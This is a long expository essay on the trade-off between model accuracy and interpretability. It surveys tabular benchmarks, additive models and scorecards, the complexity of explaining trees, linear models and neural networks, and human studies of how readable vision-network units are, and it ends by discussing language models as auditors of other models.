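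Their noisier datasets, which have more near-best trees than the cleaner ones, include the two best-known examples in this debate, the COMPAS records and FICO's credit data. Rudin's three-rule list is as accurate as the commercial COMPAS score, but that score may not be the best possible predictor. Tu and Fan found that their trees stopped improving at a depth of three on these data. This adds some support for simple models, but they didn't test other kinds of model.

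In a public challenge in 2018, FICO asked researchers to use its data to predict credit risk with a black box and explain the predictions. Rudin's group instead submitted a two-layer additive model. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* describes this model, which scores groups of related inputs and then combines the group scores. Rudin cites this work as further evidence that lenders don't have to give up accuracy for interpretability.

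### What the benchmarks show

Researchers who favour simple models chose many of these examples, so broad benchmarks are a useful check. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent realistic prediction tasks. It rates models with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset.

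*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists ratings for 99 entries as of October 2026. The last column below is based on each model's "improvability", the percentage by which the best method on each dataset has a lower error than the model, averaged across datasets.

| Model | Elo | Average rank | Approximate error, if the best method's is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,957 | 6.2 | 105 |
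| CatBoost, boosted trees | 1,400 | 39.7 | 120 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | 55.0 | 126 |
| Linear model | 988 | 80.1 | 151 |

These ratings imply that CatBoost would beat the explainable boosting machine on about 70% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. But the boosting machine's error is only roughly 5% higher than CatBoost's and 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. With default settings, the boosting machine has about the same rating (1,192) as two popular kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM (1,184) and XGBoost (1,209).

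Elo and percentage improvements can both exaggerate small differences between models. A model gains as much Elo from a narrow win as from a large one, and raising an AUC from 0.990 to 0.995 halves the error but may change very few decisions. If the argument about noise is right, complex models should gain most on clean data, but an average over all 51 datasets can't show whether they do.

The top ten entries are all tabular foundation models, a newer kind of network. Cheng and colleagues trained their own, TabAbax, entirely on artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. Given a new table, it uses the rows with known outcomes to predict the rest without further training. A prediction can depend on all the known rows through many layers of attention, so there is no tree or curve to read.

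Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. The 2026 ratings make that claim harder to believe for tabular data in general, but they don't separate noisy datasets from clean ones.

The leaderboard is also an imperfect test of readable models. It includes no single decision trees or points scorecards. The boosting machine in the table above combines models with different settings, and Erickson and colleagues by default train eight versions of each model on different parts of the data. The average of several additive models is still additive when the outcome is numerical, but averaging their probabilities for a yes/no outcome generally breaks the exact sum that makes the curves readable.

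Additive models also did well on a larger benchmark of 300 datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one in *Rethinking GA2Ms* with a curve for every input and a heat map for every pair of inputs. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting classes. But a table with 30 inputs would require 435 heat maps, so part of this accuracy comes from using more heat maps than most people could read.

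Accuracy also depends on which transparent model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, were consistently the best at predicting numbers. For yes/no outcomes, no method was consistently the best, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's properties which would be most accurate. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

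### Does the gap widen with more data?

None of these studies isolates the effect of more rows or more columns on the accuracy gap. TabArena covers only datasets with 500 to 250,000 training rows. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also use, has 27 datasets with more than 100,000 rows and groups its results by size, but its 41 methods don't include an explainable boosting machine. Billa and colleagues analyse the effects of size but include no black-box models. A direct test would train an additive model and a complex one on growing samples of the same table, then repeat this with more columns.

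The gap may well widen with more training data, because an additive model built from single-input curves and pairwise terms can't represent an interaction among three inputs, however much data it has. A boosted-tree model can learn such an interaction from enough examples, and interactions of this kind clearly mattered in the forest data described earlier.

More rows also weaken the second step in the argument from noise. The part of Semenova and colleagues' 2023 bound that depends on noise shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows. With 100 times as many rows, it is about a tenth as large, so an analyst has less reason to give up a complex model. But a simple model may still be just as accurate if the outcome depends mostly on a few separate effects.

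The effect of adding more columns is harder to predict. A default after a job loss looks random in a table without employment data, but may fit a pattern once that data is added. The new column might help a scorecard as much as it helps a neural network. But if the useful information is spread over thousands of weak inputs and their interactions, a short model has to leave most of it out.

### Photographs and text

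Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate on photographs and language, and doesn't extend her claim to those areas. She explains their dominance by saying that these problems aren't noisy, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. This can't fully explain the results for text. The next token is noisy because the same opening words can continue in many ways, yet short models predict it far less accurately than large networks do.

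The type of input matters at least as much. A single pixel means almost nothing, and moving a chair slightly to the left changes thousands of pixels without changing the correct label. Transparent image models therefore usually get their features from a neural network, and only the last step is readable.

An accuracy figure for such a model measures only how much accuracy is lost by making the last step readable. The concept bottleneck by De Santis and colleagues came within four points of the original network's accuracy on ImageNet, but the network that detects its concepts is still opaque. In language models, Guide Labs found that a concept layer reduced performance only slightly when it kept a residual that the concepts don't explain, but prediction loss was much higher in a trial without the residual.

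### Why equal accuracy doesn't settle which model is right

Two equally accurate models can make different mistakes. If each is wrong about a yes/no outcome in 2% of cases, they can disagree in at most 4%, but if each is wrong in 30%, they can disagree in up to 60%. Semenova and colleagues found in 2023 that disagreement among near-best trees tended to increase with noise on most of their datasets. So on noisy data, where a simple model is most likely to match a complex one, the choice between equally accurate models can also matter most to an individual applicant. *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) notes possible examples of the same problem in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing.

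Accuracy on ordinary test data is also a poor guide to accuracy in situations missing from the training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed groups of similar cases from the middle of each dataset, trained their additive model and LightGBM on the rest, and tested both on the removed cases. The additive model's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of 22 datasets, with a median difference of 0.12. This suggests that smooth curves can fill some gaps better than boosted trees, though the researchers searched for gaps that were hard to fill and compared only two models.

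Breiman used the Rashomon effect to criticize statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a description of nature. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, pass all the usual checks and reach different conclusions about the causes. Rudin agrees and separates prediction from causation, pointing out that past crimes help predict future ones but don't cause them. From a readable model, we can see that it uses a person's criminal record, but not what would happen if the record were different.

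She prefers to study causes by comparing people who are almost identical except for one factor, or by measuring a factor's importance across many good models instead of one. Such comparisons still depend on what the records contain. If a hospital's records omit the intensive care that asthmatic patients received, even a comparison of carefully matched patients will make asthma look protective.

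## Why does legibility fade as models grow?

At least six things can make a model harder to read as it grows. Several can affect the same model at once, and each needs a different remedy.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| The description gets too long | Each part stays readable, but nobody can take in the whole | Decision trees |
| The inputs lose their meaning | Even a short model is hard to read | Sparse final layers of image networks |
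| Training uses any channel left open | Parts carry more than their names say, and closing the channel costs accuracy | Concept bottlenecks |
| Many models fit equally well | Retraining changes the explanation but not the accuracy | Scorecards and additive models with similar inputs |
| Layers mix information | The same component is more misleading in a deeper network | Attention weights |
| The task has no short description | Every short model predicts worse, whatever its form | Photographs and text |

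Rewriting a model in another form can show whether its description is needlessly long. For example, the large tree that compares two numbers shrinks to one question once someone adds their difference as an input. If no rewriting shortens a model without making it less accurate, the task itself may be the reason for its length.

The evidence on mixing is fairly direct, because attention weights became much less reliable when networks mixed words together first.

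Near-ties occur even between models as small as five-input scorecards, and large models have them too. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they analyse it.

### Tasks without a short description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that people have so far understood a system only when they could describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think perfect play would take a huge number of rules, and that the rest would still matter a great deal whichever few a player learned.

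Suppose playing Go well takes a million rules, and the second most useful rule is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The best ten rules would supply only 20% of the total value, and the best thousand would supply 52%.

Lillicrap and Kording expect networks that recognize objects to be hard to compress as well, because the world is full of separate facts. People can't work out from a general principle that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Reading these at one per second would take 28 hours, and the compressed networks still made no sense to people. The code that defines such a network and its training takes fewer than 100 lines, so a person can understand how the network learns without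 understanding what it has learned.

This doesn't rule out a short description. Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a language in which trained networks are easy to describe.

Compression alone doesn't make a model understandable to people. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) cites research showing that any predictive model can serve as a compressor. A language model can therefore compress its training text very well and still be far too long for anyone to read.

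Single behaviours may have much shorter descriptions than the whole model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a language model. A reader might therefore study one behaviour at a time, much as they could follow one path through a large decision tree. But a general language model has many behaviours, and the neurons that can control one of them aren't necessarily everything the model uses for it.

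### What a computer can find out when a person can't

A model can be too long for people to read and still be easy for a computer to analyse. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer exact questions about a decision. In the table, "easy" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means that no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The results apply to models with yes/no inputs and outputs.

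| Question about one decision | Tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Given only some of the facts, how many of the possible cases get a "yes"? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

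The loan tree described earlier shows how a computer can find the smallest change. It flags a young applicant who has heavy credit use and a new job. To find the fewest changes that would get her approved, a program starts at the bottom of the tree:

1. *Is she young?* She is, which leads to "flag". A different age would lead to "approve", so approval from this point takes one change.
2. *Does she have a new job?* She does, which leads to "flag". A longer time in employment would take her to the age question, so approval takes 1 + 1 = 2 changes.
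3. *Is her credit use heavy?* It is, which leads to the employment question and a cost of two changes. Lower credit use would lead straight to "approve", so approval takes only one.

The answer is to lower her credit use. The program does one small calculation per question, provided that no path has two questions about the same input. A computer could process a tree with a million questions almost instantly, while a person who spent one second on each would need more than 11 days without a break.

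For a linear model, the program ranks the inputs by how far each would move the score and changes the most useful ones first. Neural networks have no such shortcut, and every known method may have to search an enormous number of combinations. Assuming an unproven conjecture in complexity theory, Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, for networks whose weights have limited precision.

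Their results concern the worst case, and they don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one. They also compare whole classes of models, so a tree with a million questions belongs to a more interpretable class than a neural network that fits on one page.

### Questions that are hard even for trees

Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is hard even for a single tree. Heavy credit use combined with either a new job or her age would be enough to flag the young applicant. A program can easily find one of these pairs by dropping facts one at a time and keeping only those needed to guarantee the decision, but which pair it finds depends on the order in which it tries to drop them. In a larger tree, one order may leave three facts and another ten, and the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

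*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that it is also hard to tell whether a fact appears in none of these sets. An applicant faces this problem if she wants to know whether her age is part of any minimal reason for the decision.

Questions about a whole tree can be easier to answer than questions about one decision. Bassan and colleagues consider sets of inputs that are enough to determine the decision for every possible applicant. They prove that only one such set contains no unnecessary inputs, and a program can find it quickly in a tree.

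In linear models, by contrast, it is easy to find the smallest set of facts behind one decision but hard to find the smallest set of inputs that settles every decision. Suppose a scorecard gives 10, 20, 30 and 1 points for four conditions and flags anyone with at least 30. The one-point condition never changes the result, because the other points can't add up to 29, but a reader who saw its weight would reasonably think it sometimes did.

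To find such conditions, a program has to work out which totals the other weights can reach. This is a classic hard problem when the weights are numbers with many digits, but it is easy when they are small whole numbers, which is another advantage of points scorecards.

Combining simple models also makes these questions harder to answer. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that all four questions in the table are hard for large collections of trees, even if each tree is tiny. If the number of trees is small and fixed, all the questions become easy except the one about the smallest set of facts. Three trees with 100 endpoints each have at most a million combinations of endpoints, while 500 such trees have up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A few deep trees are therefore easier for a computer to explain than many shallow ones, though a person would probably rather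 read a shallow tree.

Combining just two linear models can make their output hard to explain. Suppose one model outputs yes when a sum of points is at least 100, and the other outputs yes when the same sum is at most 100. Both output yes only if the sum is exactly 100, so a program that explains their joint output again has to work out which exact totals are possible.

According to *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), the first three questions in the table are easy to answer for additive models whose curves are splines, but hard when a neural network computes each curve and the inputs can take any value in a range. To answer them, a program needs each curve's highest and lowest values. A plot may not show these, because the network could produce a narrow spike between two plotted points.

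### Are the parts of larger vision models easier to read?

A larger network might have more readable units, because it has room to give each feature its own neuron. (A unit is a neuron, or a group of neurons that detects the same pattern in different parts of an image.) Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine image networks, which had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on anywhere from about one million to 400 million images.

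Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated it more. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks.

When the examples were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, while guessing would have scored 50%. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets produced more readable units. None of the other eight networks clearly beat GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest.

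Even the 80% accuracy overstated how interpretable the units were, because the new images were the ones that activated each unit most and least strongly. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the networks, accuracy dropped sharply. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports a similar drop for many features found by sparse autoencoders. A name based only on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the rest.

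*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares images by similarity. Its average scores for the original networks correlated at 0.98 with the human ones. The program then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, and more accurate networks tended to have less readable units. The same pattern appeared within networks as they trained.

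Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues then found a flaw in the 2023 test (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026). They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about a unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weak examples. In 2023 the first network had beaten the second by 83% to 80%, but the second comes out ahead when each score is compared with its own baseline. The program from 2024 imitates the same test, so it may have the same flaw.

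Colin and colleagues designed a new test using features from sparse autoencoders. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in words. The results below come from 377 people who passed the checks.

| Network | What it learned from | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 |
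| ViT-S, a smaller version | Labelled photographs | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 |

ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S on both measures, so size alone can't explain the low scores. The other four networks are about as large as ViT-B but were trained differently. People found it easier to interpret features that were active in a small part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such features, beat DINOv2 on both measures. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 scored lowest on both measures, so confidence is a poor guide to understanding.

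Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between readability and performance, and conclude that the two don't trade off. But six networks are too few to rule out a trade-off, and the correlations between readability and accuracy at classifying images or marking out objects were all negative.

### Is training to blame?

Some researchers think developers could avoid much of this opacity. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that AI systems become more opaque as they become more capable because of how people build them. Adebayo runs Guide Labs, which points out that standard training does not explicitly require superposition, the overlapping storage of concepts. The company presents its own results as evidence that opacity is "not a law of nature". Guide Labs has a commercial interest in this view, but other evidence supports part of it.

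Korznikov and colleagues found that making the dense MLPs in their small language models 32 times as wide raised the readability score of the neurons by about 10 percentage points, and making the MLPs sparse by limiting the number of active neurons added another 20. They also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and each neuron in the dense copy mixed together about 150 of the sparse model's neurons. A network can therefore be unreadable even when it does nearly the same calculation as a readable one.

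The evidence is weaker for large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that adding named concepts raises prediction loss by a small amount that doesn't grow with the model. But the layers beneath the concepts are still opaque, and OpenAI's researchers had trouble keeping larger sparse transformers readable.

Training also improves only what its objective measures. Concept bottlenecks learned to match their labels but still leaked other information. Even if every part of a model had an accurate name, there would be too many parts for a person to read. Training methods probably explain much of why the parts of large networks are hard to understand, but a complicated task would still take a long description if those methods changed.

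### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model can read thousands of rules or graphs, which would exhaust a person. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a superhuman AI might understand networks that people never could. Language models are already useful auditors. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the flaws planted in the stroke models, though it also reported some that weren't there. Zimmermann and colleagues mention research that casts doubt on whether language models describe neurons correctly.

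Machine readers could therefore get past the limit on how much a person can read, but people would then depend on the machines' summaries being faithful. If a task has no short description, even a perfect reader has to leave something out of a short summary.

Random tests can catch common errors in a summary. If the summary is wrong about one case in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of missing every error. With 100,000 cases, the chance falls below 0.01%. But random testing works only if the tests include the kinds of cases that will matter later.

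A better reader doesn't make the hard questions easy, because the limits apply to every computer program, including an AI. Such a reader might still find good answers in practice, and people can check some kinds of answers much more easily than others.

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to assess applicants and a language model to generate explanations. If a rejected applicant's explanation is that lower credit use would get her approved, she can check this by changing one entry and running the network again. If the explanation is instead that her credit use and new job guaranteed the refusal, whatever her other details, a single counterexample would disprove it, but no known method can quickly confirm it for every neural network. An ordinary program could confirm it for a decision tree, even one far too large to read.
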